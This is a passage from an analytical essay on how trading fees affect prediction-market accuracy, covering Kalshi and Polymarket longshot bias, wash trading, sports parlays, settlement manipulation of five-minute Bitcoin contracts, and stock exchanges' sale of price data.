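In Whelan's model, Kalshi's fee leaves longshots slightly too cheap, but on Kalshi they are too expensive. Bürgi and colleagues collected the last price before closing and up to ten earlier daily prices for contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. Counting the Yes and No sides separately, they had 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts. Two-thirds of the prices were 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more.

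Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their stake on average, while buyers above 50 cents made a small profit. The error in the prices as forecasts is much smaller. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to all Yes prices implies that a 5-cent contract pays out about 3.4% of the time and a 95-cent contract about 96.5%. A reader who wants to know whether something is likely can ignore an error of about 1.5 percentage points, but it costs the buyer of a 5-cent contract almost a third of their stake, and the buyer of a 2-cent contract far more.

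Kalshi's fee explains little of those losses. Someone who lost 60% after paying a fee of 6.5% of the price would have lost 57% without it. Makers paid no fee in this period and still lost money on cheap contracts. Whelan constructed one fee that makes longshots too expensive, by applying Kalshi's formula only to winners and doubling the rate. Kalshi doesn't charge that way, and the effect on prices in the example was only a few per cent.

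A fee could do harm in another way, by making an existing error unprofitable to correct. Someone who knows that a 5-cent Yes is worth 3.4 cents can buy No at 95 cents and expect to gain 1.6 cents. Kalshi's fee takes 0.33 cents of that. At this price, then, the fee can protect an error of up to a third of a cent, about a fifth of the error in the data. Bürgi and colleagues suggest other reasons why nobody has traded the rest away:

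- Most markets are too small for professionals. Even in the busiest tenth, total volume averaged only about $526,000.
- The profit is risky. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%.
- Traders may not have known about the pattern until researchers published it.

The model attributes the bias itself to people overrating small chances. The average belief about an event with true probability π is π + β(0.5 − π), and individual beliefs scatter around that average. With β at 0.09, people on average give an event with a 5% chance about 9%. The model fitted the losses of makers and takers well only when β was between 0.06 and 0.12. With β at zero, the model's makers always made money and did best on the cheapest contracts, the opposite of what happened.

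This shows that something pushes people towards longshots, but it doesn't prove that they misjudge the odds. The traders in the model care only about expected profit, so they can't buy a 3-cent contract for the thrill. Some real traders presumably do, and prices alone aren't enough to tell them apart from traders who think the contract is more likely to pay out than its price implies.

The fee does affect how losses fall on makers and takers. Averaged over contracts, makers lost 9.6% and takers 31.5%. Both groups can lose on average, even though trading is zero-sum before fees, because the average counts a 3-cent contract as heavily as a 97-cent one. For a contract priced at p dollars, the fee is 0.07 × (1 − p) of the price, or about 3.5% for a typical contract, so it explains perhaps 3 or 4 points of the 22-point gap. The rest arises because takers hold more extreme beliefs, accept worse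 prices and buy more of the cheapest contracts.

### Similar fees, different errors

Le found that the subjects with the highest fees on Kalshi did not have the least accurate prices, which suggests that fees are not a major cause of inaccuracy. Sports trades carried a higher average fee than political trades (1.33 cents per contract against 1.18), but sports prices missed the actual win rates by 0.8 percentage points on average and political prices by 11.7. Political prices lie too close to 50%. For example, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before settlement pays out about 83% of the time.

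Le computed these fees from the formula and did not observe what traders actually paid. The test could also miss a fee that is nearly the same everywhere, which could make all prices slightly less accurate without causing any difference between subjects. But it does rule out fees as the explanation for the largest errors. Political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out 89% of the time, a 14-point error. Kalshi's fee at that price is 1.3 cents, which could discourage traders from correcting the last point or so of the error, but not the rest.

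(Bürgi and colleagues found no unusually strong bias in politics. They counted each daily price once and looked only at the last ten days of trading, while Le's measure gives more weight to large trades and includes prices from months before settlement.)

### Longshots on Polymarket, with and without fees

Polymarket allows a more direct check because for years it charged no trading fees. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades up to March 2026 and calculated what each purchase would have earned if held to settlement. The table shows the average return before fees on purchases below 10 cents.

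| Purchases below 10 cents | Every market counts equally | Every dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All markets | −6.3% | −19.3% |
| Markets without fees | −5.2% | −20.8% |
| Markets with fees | −13.0% | +10.0% |

Longshot buyers lost money in markets without fees, so fees aren't needed to produce the longshot bias. Whether fees make it worse depends on which column is used. The dollar-weighted figures are very uncertain because a few large bets dominate them. For all markets, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.

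Whether the bias appears at all depends on how one counts. A presidential election on Polymarket is one event with a separate market for each candidate, most of whom lose. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe combined the purchases within each event and counted every event equally, longshot buyers gained 4.1%. Events with many markets had lower returns, and they have more influence when each market counts separately. The bias was clearest in politics and cryptocurrency and absent in sports.

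Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, also found that cheap contracts paid out slightly less than they cost and expensive ones slightly more. Buyers below 10 cents lost about 0.2 cents per contract, and buyers between 80 and 90 cents gained about 1 cent. This is the usual bias, although Qin and Yang called it a reversal of that bias in the first version of their paper.

### The 2026 fees as a natural experiment

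Qin and Yang mainly study how trading works on Polymarket, using data on every trade on the platform's first exchange from November 2022 until it closed on 28 April 2026. The blockchain records which party was the taker, the one who accepted the other's offer, so they did not have to guess. Fees began in January 2026 for cryptocurrency, in February for some sports leagues and in March for politics, entertainment and most other subjects. Qin and Yang compared each market before and after its fee began, with markets that did not yet have fees as a control for platform-wide changes.

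For the main group of markets they estimate three changes that bear on the signal:

| Measure | Estimated change after fees | Their warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bid-ask spread | +0.8 cents | Implausibly high t-statistic |
| One-sidedness of trading (0 to 1) | +0.016 | Already changing before fees |
| Suspected wash trading, as a share of trading | −0.04 percentage points | Nobody has validated the detector |

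One-sidedness measures how far buying outweighs selling, or the reverse, within each batch of trades. Qin and Yang think casual traders, who are sensitive to costs, left when the fees began. The remaining takers were more likely to know something the makers didn't, so makers quoted wider spreads to protect themselves. Makers always face this adverse selection, but they now had fewer casual traders to cover its cost.

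Qin and Yang's own warnings weaken that account. The one-sidedness measure was already moving before the fees began, so they don't treat its change as a causal estimate. Trading was also migrating to Polymarket's second exchange towards the end of the sample. The t-statistic for the spread, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty, is 176. They concede that values above 100 are not credible and probably mean that the method understates the uncertainty. They also used a standard estimator that can be biased when a change reaches groups at different times and affects them differently, and they left the usual remedies for later work.

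The size of the spread effect is hard to reconcile with the yearly median spreads, which were 0.67 cents in 2025 and 0.78 cents in 2026. Some of the 2026 trading came before the fees, and a median can hide large changes in thinly traded markets. Even so, an effect larger than the typical spread should have changed the median more.

Wider spreads make the signal vaguer, but Qin and Yang did not measure whether prices became less accurate after the fees. Across 1,019 settled markets, they found that Brier scores were worse where trading was more one-sided and better where spreads were wider. Combining those relationships with the estimated effects of fees would imply that fees improved the Brier score by about 0.03, which is hard to believe. Qin and Yang think scores were better where spreads were wider because wide spreads are typical of niche markets, where specialists do most of the trading.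 Comparing different markets can't show how a fee affects accuracy in any one of them.

### Fake volume in the free years

Fees may have reduced suspected wash trading, but the estimated drop of 0.04 percentage points is tiny compared with the amount other researchers found in the fee-free years. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for groups of accounts that traded mostly with one another. Beyoud (2025) reports in *Polymarket volume inflated by 'artificial' activity, study finds* that they attributed an average of 25% of Polymarket's volume over three years to such trading. The share was about 60% in December 2024, 5% the following May and 20% in early October 2025. It was higher in sports (45%) than in elections (17%).

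These figures are also estimates. Sirolly and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate market-making can resemble wash trading, and they don't accuse Polymarket of taking part. They suspect that traders hoped to qualify for a future Polymarket token, since crypto companies often give new tokens to their most active users. Free trading and being able to open many pseudonymous accounts made the practice cheap.

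Qin and Yang used a different detector, which flags trades that form closed loops of up to five steps between accounts. It flagged almost nothing in the typical market in any category. If the Columbia estimates are even roughly right, it misses most wash trading, and the small decline in flagged trades is weak evidence of how much wash trading the fees deterred.

Fees raise the cost of faking volume by an amount that depends on the contract's price. At Kalshi's taker rate, generating $1 million of volume costs $35,000 at 50 cents but only $700 at 99 cents. A wash trader who cares only about volume would therefore trade contracts priced near $1.

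Wash trading need not move the price, since the same people are on both sides, but it inflates the volume figure. Readers may trust a price more when it appears to reflect millions of dollars in trades, and investors may use volume to compare platforms. Beyoud notes that the study appeared soon after Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced an investment of up to $2 billion in Polymarket. A platform that charges no fees and hopes to attract investors still benefits from high volume, whether or not the trades are real.

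### PredictIt's charges and its record

PredictIt, the academic exchange with the $850 cap, had some of the heaviest fees in the 2024 election, taking 10% of traders' profits and 5% of withdrawals. In Whelan's model, a 10% commission on winnings at a price of 50 cents keeps out everyone who puts the probability between 47.4% and 52.6%, a wider range than under Kalshi's formula. If fees seriously damaged accuracy, PredictIt's forecasts should have been poor.

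*Prediction Markets?*, by Clinton and Huang, compared more than 2,500 political markets on PredictIt, Kalshi, Polymarket and the Iowa exchange over the last five weeks of the campaign. PredictIt was the most accurate, with 93% of its markets predicting the outcome correctly, according to *The Accuracy Paradox* (Mammoth Times, 2026), a syndicated article about the study.

The measure is open to dispute. A price is a probability, so it can "predict correctly" only by being on the right side of 50 cents, and that test treats 51 cents and 99 cents as the same forecast. An exchange can also score higher by listing easier questions. If one exchange lists only contracts priced at 95 cents and another only contracts at 60 cents, and both are perfectly calibrated, the first gets 95% right and the second 60%. As with Brier scores, a fair ranking needs the same questions on every exchange. On one shared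 question, the national race, Crane and Strumpf found PredictIt less accurate than Kalshi and Polymarket, but PredictIt's cap on stakes may have hurt its prices more than its fees did.

PredictIt's record is therefore not good evidence that heavy charges are either harmful or harmless. Better evidence comes from the losses on longshots in Polymarket's fee-free markets and from the size of Kalshi's errors relative to its fees.

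### Who pays, and for what

On that evidence, fees mainly change how losses are divided among traders. Takers pay more than makers, and buyers of longshots, who were already losing to other traders, pay the largest share of their stake. Fees probably also make prices slightly less accurate. Kalshi's taker fee can make it unprofitable for takers to correct errors of up to 1.75 cents when the price is 50 cents, and the limit is lower at other prices. Makers pay a quarter of that fee, so they can correct smaller errors if someone accepts their offers. The effect may be larger in thinly traded markets, where a fee that drives away casual traders can leave makers with nobody to trade with, but Qin and Yang's data don't show whether this happens.

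Removing fees would not clearly make an exchange more accurate. When Polymarket charged no fees, traders still lost money on longshots, a good deal of the volume was fake, and the company had to cover its costs some other way. Lower fees are a more plausible alternative because British exchanges manage to charge less, though Kalshi runs a much wider range of markets.

Under its fee formula, Kalshi also earns the most per contract when the price is 50 cents. A taker pays 1.75 cents on a contract at that price, 25 times the 0.07 cents charged at 99 cents. The fee per contract therefore falls as the outcome becomes clearer. An operator that relies on this fee earns most from questions that stay uncertain until the end and settle quickly, freeing traders' money for new trades.

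## Sports parlays and five-minute Bitcoin contracts

A basketball game is close to an ideal product under Kalshi's fee formula because its outcome stays uncertain for about two hours and the contracts settle the same evening. In March 2025 Kalshi opened markets on single games of the men's college basketball tournament. The gambling trade site InGame found that sports made up about 10% of Kalshi's volume in the three weeks before the launch and 75% afterwards. By February 2026 sports brought in roughly 90% of Kalshi's fees, or about $1.3 billion a year, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in PYMNTS's *Prediction Markets Chip Away at Sports Betting's Territory*.

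In May 2026, Kalshi's general counsel put sports' share of trading volume at "something like 70%". The Event Horizon's *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume?* found from trading data that contracts on single sports events made up 61% of volume in the 30 days to 12 May, and parlays another 26%. A parlay is a bet that pays only if several conditions, called legs, are all met, for example that the Lakers win and LeBron James scores more than 20 points. Nearly all parlays on Kalshi involve sports, so the true share was about 87%.

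Parlays grew quickly after that. Ramsey and Gouker (2026) reported in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* that parlays made up 61% of Kalshi's $4.89 billion in volume on the first full weekend of the American football season, and other sports contracts made up 29%. Polymarket's trading is more varied. According to Pew Research Center, politics makes up 32% of volume there, compared with 4% on Kalshi, and cryptocurrency makes up 20%, compared with 7%.

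### What the volume figures hide

Kalshi's volume figure counts every contract as one dollar, whatever the buyer paid. Someone who spends $1 on 100 contracts at 1 cent each adds $100 to the total. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports a record day in September 2026, with $3.01 billion of volume and $18.2 million in fees. Long-shot parlays made up 38% of the volume, but customers staked only $4.1 million on them. If Kalshi's standard taker fee applied, those bets brought in less than $300,000, under 2% of the day's fees.

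Parlays as a whole earn Kalshi much more than the long shots do. Parlay fees were only $3.7 million in the last three months of 2025, around 2% of Kalshi's total fees, according to InGame. Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* estimates at least $35 million for January to April 2026. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) puts the total from the launch in September 2025 to early November 2026 at about $400 million, on $7.1 billion of stakes. If these estimates are comparable, parlay fees rose from roughly $9 million a month in early 2026 to $60 million a month between May and October.

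Customers also lost about $609 million on the bets themselves, so fees and losses together took about 14 cents of every dollar staked. NPR's *Kalshi says it's not a sportsbook even as World Cup bets surge* (2026) explains that Kalshi doesn't earn directly from those losses because customers bet against other traders. One exception is its in-house market maker, Kalshi Trading, whose income is not public.

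Kalshi is paid by the trade, so it has a reason to promote bets that people repeat, and it does. According to Bartlett, 87% of the more than 7 million markets Kalshi has listed are parlays that software assembled from other contracts. In spring 2026, the company filled its pages with suggested parlays. One for a Timberwolves–Spurs playoff game had 18 legs and offered $185 for $1, and a few thousand customers lost a total of $48,000 on it. In August 2026, Polymarket opened parlays to all its users on the same day that Kalshi began charging the makers who price them (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*).

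### Sports prices by time left in the game

Sports prices can still be accurate. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) compares prices with results for 23 million Kalshi trades on who would win basketball, baseball and ice hockey games between March and May 2026. For trades made between 30 minutes and four hours before the end of a game, prices matched win rates almost exactly.

In the last ten minutes they did not. The simpler of Moshrefi's two main fits multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a number γ, where 1 means perfect calibration:

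win rate = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

In the last ten minutes, γ was about 1.3 in all three sports, which implies that a contract priced at 25 cents would win about 19% of the time. The actual pattern was more extreme than this curve can show, especially in ice hockey, where teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that people with losing positions overpay for the other side to limit their losses, but says other explanations, such as herding, would also fit.

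A more mundane explanation is that Moshrefi counts back from the end of the game, and nobody knew when that would be at the time of the trade. Suppose a hockey team is one goal down with five minutes left and trades at 20 cents. If it equalises, the game goes to overtime and finishes much later, so the trade no longer falls in the last ten minutes. The trades that do fall there come mostly from games in which the comeback failed. So 20 cents could have been the right price at the time, even though almost none of the teams in that group won. This would also explain why the effect was largest in hockey and smallest in basketball, where a trailing team can more easily win without overtime. The result is therefore not a good reason for someone watching a live game to value a 20-cent team at less than 20 cents.

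### The price of a parlay

If a parlay's legs are independent, its fair price is the product of the legs' prices. Moshrefi compared this product with the actual price for 12,639 parlays from two weeks in spring 2026. The sample used only legs from different games with between 30 minutes and four hours left, when the prices of single bets were accurate.

| Legs | Median parlay price ÷ product of leg prices |
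|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.31 |

The markup grows by about 3% per leg. Ten legs at 60 cents each have a 0.6% chance of all winning, so a fair parlay would pay about $165 for $1. With a 22% markup, it pays about $135 before fees. The figures for ten and eleven legs come from fewer than 70 trades each, but parlays with at least 11 legs made up 47% of parlay volume on the football weekend that Ramsey and Gouker describe.

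Parlay customers on Kalshi cannot shop around for a better price. Kalshi sends each request to professional market makers, such as the trading firm Susquehanna, and the customer can only accept or reject the quote. In an ordinary market, someone who thought the price was too high could post a lower bid or sell.

Moshrefi also found that parlays priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because parlays at those prices mostly have two or three legs, and short parlays carried no markup over their legs. Either customers tend to pick overpriced legs, or the favourites they picked happened to do badly in those two weeks. Thousands of parlays can depend on the same few games, so bad luck is a real possibility.

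Few people read the price of a ten-leg parlay as a forecast. Overpriced parlays cost their buyers money, but the prices of the individual games, which people do read as forecasts, stay accurate for most of the game.

### A new Bitcoin contract every five minutes

Like the parlay, Polymarket's bet on the price of Bitcoin is a product that people can trade again and again. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is at or above its starting price after five minutes. A new one opens every five minutes, or 288 a day. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, note that within months Polymarket's five- and fifteen-minute cryptocurrency contracts had traded over $4 billion and roughly tripled the platform's daily volume.

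Fee income was smaller than one would expect from that growth. About 1.75 billion five-minute Bitcoin contracts traded in the first eight weeks. The fee was highest at even odds, at around 0.8 cents per contract, so takers paid at most about $14 million, and Polymarket paid some of that to makers as rebates.

Until August, the contract settled on one reading of Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes, taken from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader can move Bitcoin's price for a few seconds by buying a lot of it, but cannot influence the outcome of an inflation report. Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, and a trader has bought 20,000 contracts on "up" at 10 cents each, for $2,000. The trader then buys enough Bitcoin to lift it above the starting price and sells it a moment later, losing $1,000 including costs.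 If this works one time in three, the contracts pay about $6,700 on average, for an outlay of $3,000.

A trader could feasibly spend enough to push Bitcoin's price across a contract's line because the price is usually close to it. Bitcoin's median move over five minutes was 0.066%. The median contract had about 105,000 shares traded, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest exchange, but the trader only has to outweigh the trading in the last few seconds.

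### Why this makes Bitcoin's price less informative

Dai and colleagues model Bitcoin as worth either 1 more or 1 less than its starting price, with equal probability. A share π of ordinary trades come from people who know which. If someone sells early in the window, the market maker lowers the price to π below the starting price. If an ordinary purchase follows, the two trades cancel out and the price returns to its starting level, which is the threshold that decides the contract.

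But the late purchase may come from someone who holds "up" contracts and knows nothing about Bitcoin's value. It then carries no information, and the right price would still be −π. Let p be the chance that such a manipulator is present. A manipulator always buys in this situation, while an ordinary trader buys with probability (1 − π²)/2. The market maker can't tell them apart and averages over both:

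price after a late purchase = −πp / (p + (1 − p)(1 − π²)/2).

With no manipulator, the price returns to 0. In Dai and colleagues' numerical example, π is 0.3 and a manipulator earns most by being present about 4% of the time. The price then recovers only to about −0.025, because an informed person's purchase moves it too little to fully reflect what that person knows. The manipulator also crowds out informed traders in the last moments, which further reduces the information in the price, although this effect is partly due to the model's assumption that only one trade can happen then.

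The ordinary buyer of an "up" contract also loses. In this example, the price recovers less after an early sale, so the contract pays out 47% of the time, but the buyer still pays 50 cents for it. Meanwhile, the Bitcoin market looks healthier because market makers worry less about informed buyers and offer better prices.

### What happened on Binance

The data match most of the model's predictions. Compared with the months before Polymarket's short contracts existed, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window, and the price moved 15% more. In the 6% of windows in which the contract was still near even odds, the jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. Price changes caused by real news should last, but about a tenth of the final ten-second price move reversed within ten seconds of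 the close, and about a quarter did when the contract had been near even odds.

This damage to Bitcoin's price was too small and brief for people to notice if they used the price for anything slower than these contracts. The damage to the contracts was greater. Dai and colleagues compared the size of the final burst of Binance orders with a typical ten seconds in the same window, and labelled the top tenth, about 1,600 windows, as manipulated. When the burst in one of these windows went against a side that Polymarket priced at 90% or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such favourites in other windows.

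That comparison overstates the effect of manipulation. A large burst of buying raises the price whatever the buyer's motive, so honest traders who bought heavily in the last ten seconds would also overturn some close results. The 34% also counts only bursts that went against the favourite, while the 1% covers windows with small bursts in either direction. There were only 304 such bursts against the favourite among about 16,000 contracts, and 104 of them succeeded.

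Dai and colleagues identify as manipulators the 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. These accounts made $8.2 million before fees in those windows and roughly broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Some of the $8.2 million is probably luck, because the accounts were chosen partly for their profits in those windows, and accounts that were only lucky there would also break even elsewhere.

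Dai and colleagues argue against explaining the late orders as innocent hedging. A maker who has sold "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can buy Bitcoin as protection. But such a maker would buy gradually as the contracts sold, they argue, whereas Binance's net flow was close to zero for most of the window and reached about $1.7 million in the last ten seconds. There is also little to hedge when one side is almost certain to win, because a small move in Bitcoin hardly changes the contract's value. The timing argument is stronger, because a contract can become sensitive again within seconds if Bitcoin is trading close to the price that decides the outcome.

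Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same single reading and was the most heavily traded of the group before the five-minute version launched. Order flow rose by only about 7% at its closes, with no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal. Bitcoin can drift further from the starting price in fifteen minutes than in five, so a purchase of a given size is less likely to decide the result.

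### The change to a 60-second average

The paper first appeared on 30 June 2026, Bloomberg covered it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced a new settlement rule on 30 July. The five-minute contract began settling on the average price over 30 seconds on 7 August, and over 60 seconds on 14 August. A purchase that lifts the price for only the last ten seconds now moves the settlement value a sixth as much as it did before August.

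| | 12 Feb – 8 Apr | 20 May – 6 Aug | 14 Aug – 31 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Single reading | Single reading | 60-second average |
| Extra order flow in the last ten seconds | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Favourites at 90% or more that lost after a large burst against them | 34.2% | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Such favourites that lost in other windows | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of the flagged accounts in manipulated windows | $8.2 million (821 accounts) | $7.4 million (921 accounts) | $8,000 (the same 921) |

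The order flow is the best evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone picked the winning accounts. Before the change, the late jump was about 3.3 times as large in near-even windows as in the rest. Afterwards the difference disappeared, and so did the reversals. Manipulation explains this well, since a trader with another reason to buy Bitcoin at that moment would not care how Polymarket settled its contracts. The fall in profits is weaker evidence, because accounts that had won by luck would also have stopped winning, and only 323 of the 921 accounts were still trading.

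Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their purchases over the full minute, but eleven weeks is a short time to look for such a change.

A better design was already available. In November 2025, the futures exchange CME Group had registered hourly event contracts that settle on an average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Polymarket's income depended on contracts that settle quickly, and a five-minute contract still does so when it uses an average price. Revenue therefore explains why Polymarket listed such short contracts, but the decision to settle them on a single price reading looks more like carelessness. The company corrected it a month after the research appeared.

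### Forecasts that people use

Kalshi's economic contracts are its strongest claim to being an information platform. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's forecasts of interest rates and economic data with surveys and with forecasts derived from other markets. Its forecasts of interest-rate decisions were "roughly consistent" with those of the professionals whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street's, Study Says* (2026). Kalshi's prices also update by the minute, while the survey comes out about every six weeks.

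Katz told Fortune (2026) that much of Kalshi's advantage comes from a single meeting in September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by half a percentage point. Kalshi's traders had given that outcome more weight than other forecasters did. It was the only decision in the study that the others got wrong. The study is good evidence that Kalshi matches the professionals, but one meeting isn't enough to show that it beats them.

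Kalshi published a study of its own accuracy in August 2026. The study covered 2.24 million resolved markets, according to *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026). *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. Markets on elections and economic indicators were the most accurate. Sports markets and "mentions" markets, where traders bet on which words a public figure will say, were less accurate.

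The ranking partly reflects how hard the questions are. A close game is hard to predict, and even a perfectly calibrated 60-cent price has an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with about 0.05 for a perfectly calibrated 95-cent price on a safe election seat. When Le compared prices with win rates instead, the order reversed, with sports far ahead of politics. Kalshi's sports prices are probably its best calibrated, but they probably tell people less than its economic and election prices do.

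Election markets can also favor the loser. In August 2026, Kalshi gave a 95% chance of winning to a candidate who lost a Wisconsin race. One of its founders rightly replied that "5% is not 0%," according to Fortune (2026).

### Does popular betting pay for the informative markets?

If sports bring in $1.3 billion a year and 90% of fees, everything else brings in about $140 million. Sports revenue can pay for staff, regulation and software that the economic markets also use. Kalshi didn't need that revenue to start those markets, since it operated for nearly four years before it listed single games, though presumably not at a profit.

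A direct subsidy from sports bettors to prices in other markets is harder to find. Bartlett showed that traders who overbet on Yes cover makers' losses to better-informed traders, but both groups trade in the same markets. Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract on questions about a single company or person, where overbetting was heaviest, and 0.82 cents on broad economic and financial ones. Losses on parlays don't make it more profitable to post offers on next month's inflation figure. Sports could still help indirectly if they bring in customers or trading firms who later move to other markets.

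Sports contracts could instead draw trading away from politics and economics, but the volume figures are weak evidence that they do. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports $2.7 billion of trading on the midterms, against $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. Kalshi's record Saturday in September exceeded the whole midterm total, although much of that day's volume was long-shot parlays counted at face value. But 2024 was a presidential year, and traders have already put roughly $3 billion into 2028 contracts. Politics' share of Kalshi's volume, now 4%, fell because sports grew, which doesn't mean that fewer people trade on politics. A proper test would compare the spreads and accuracy of the economic markets before and after March 2025, when single-game contracts arrived.

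Kalshi also has a commercial reason to keep the prices in its economic markets accurate. According to Hoffman, it wants Wall Street customers, has hired a former Standard Chartered executive to build an institutional business, and is building a terminal to compete with Bloomberg's. Those customers would pay for the forecasts themselves, as hardly any of its current users do.

The greater danger to the informative markets may be legal. Sports betting draws most of the opposition to Kalshi, and laws written against sports contracts can cover all the others too. The Event Horizon reported that in May 2026 both chambers of Minnesota's legislature approved a bill that would make it a felony to host or advertise a prediction market in the state. The bill also covered contracts on inflation and interest rates.

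## Stock exchanges that sell price data and speed

Kalshi and Polymarket show their prices to anyone for free and charge for trades. US stock exchanges do nearly the opposite. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) uses fee schedules and company accounts for 2015 to show that the average trading fee was $0.0001 per share on each side, or one cent for 100 shares. The exchanges earned several times as much from selling speed. That income came from direct data feeds, which deliver an exchange's prices as soon as it can send them, and from colocation, the right to keep a computer close to the exchange's own.

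Investors who can wait pay little or nothing for price data. In the US, the exchanges jointly own a "consolidated tape", a public feed of trades and quotes from all of them that arrives slightly later than the direct feeds. Prices 15 or 20 minutes old are free. Oxera's *What's the data on market data* (2022) argues that these are enough for people who only want to know what a portfolio or fund is worth.

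In 2015 the three big US exchange groups took in $555–623 million from stock-market data and $437–485 million from colocation and connections. Subtracting the $317 million they received from the consolidated tape leaves $675–791 million in revenue from speed. Budish and colleagues estimate that this reached $1.3–1.5 billion in 2022, assuming growth of 10% a year. Exchanges report this income too incompletely for outsiders to check the estimate.

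Exchanges have long restricted access to their prices. In 1817 the New York stock board's constitution forbade members to give prices "to any printer for publication". In 1905 the Supreme Court compared the Chicago Board of Trade's quotations to a trade secret, and exchanges have owned their price data ever since.

### Why an exchange would keep some traders behind

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, charging for market data makes prices less informative because fewer traders pay to be informed. Cespa and Foucault (2014) asked in *Sale of Price Information by Exchanges* how much an exchange would charge for data if it also earned money from trading.

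The model has two kinds of trader. Liquidity traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash. Speculators are professional firms that post offers and profit when liquidity traders push the price away from that value. Each speculator has a private, imperfect estimate of the value, which past prices can improve. Each price reflects both what earlier speculators knew and the random effect of that moment's orders, and a trader who sees the whole sequence can partly separate the two. Speculators who buy the data see every price up to the last trade, while the others see prices several trades late.

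A speculator with better information bets more heavily against a wrong price. As more speculators buy the data, the price therefore moves closer to the asset's value, but this leaves less profit for all of them. In the model, the most that a speculator would pay to take part in the market is

payoff = (g/2) × ln(pricing error / uncertainty),

where g is the speculator's tolerance for risk, the pricing error is the average squared gap between price and value, and the uncertainty is the variance of the value given everything that the speculator knows. Buying the data reduces the buyer's uncertainty and so raises the buyer's payoff. It also reduces the pricing error, which lowers everyone else's. Each speculator wants the data, but speculators as a group do better when nobody has it than when everybody does.

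The exchange charges every speculator for access and charges extra for real-time prices. Let B be the payoff of a speculator with the data, N the payoff of one without it, and s the share who buy. The highest access fee that everyone will pay is N, and the highest data fee is B − N. The exchange's income per speculator is then

s(B − N) + N = sB + (1 − s)N,

which is the average payoff of all speculators. An exchange that collects all of its speculators' gains wants those gains to be large, so it has a reason to preserve the errors they feed on. It never sells the data to everyone, and under some conditions it sells none.

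The table shows results calculated from the model's equations for one of Cespa and Foucault's examples. The amounts have no real-world unit, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Speculators with real-time prices | Pricing error | Access fee | Data fee | Exchange's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 0.207 | – | 0.207 |
| 6% (the exchange's choice) | 0.717 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.207 |
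| All | 0.440 | 0.063 | 0.085 | 0.148 |

In the model, the exchange earns less than half a per cent more by selling data to 6% of speculators than by selling to nobody. Selling to all of them would reduce its income by 29% and the pricing error by 39%. Giving the data away and charging 0.148 for access would earn it the same as selling to all. The exchange therefore rejects a more accurate design because that design would earn it less.

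This result assumes that liquidity traders keep trading however much they lose, but real investors can take their orders to another exchange. When Cespa and Foucault required the exchange in their model to refund part of liquidity traders' losses, as it might have to if rivals were competing for them, it charged less for data and more speculators bought it. With a large enough refund, the exchange spread the data more widely than a company selling only information would. Trading income can also lead the exchange to release free prices sooner. In an example with ten rounds of trading, a pure data seller would delay free prices for as long as possible, while the exchange earned most with a delay of three rounds.

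### Free data, costly data and no data

*Differential Access to Price Information in Financial Markets* (Easley, O'Hara and Yang, 2016) also concludes that selling price data makes prices less accurate, but for a different reason. In the paper's model, traders who don't buy the data must place orders without knowing the price they will pay. That extra risk makes them trade less, so prices reflect less of what they know.

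Their formula for the informativeness of the price simplifies if every other quantity in it equals 1. It is then

s(1 + 2s) / (1 + s + s²),

where s is again the share of traders who buy. If everyone buys, informativeness is 1. If half do, it is 0.57, and an observer who tries to work out the asset's value from the price gets a signal only a third as precise.

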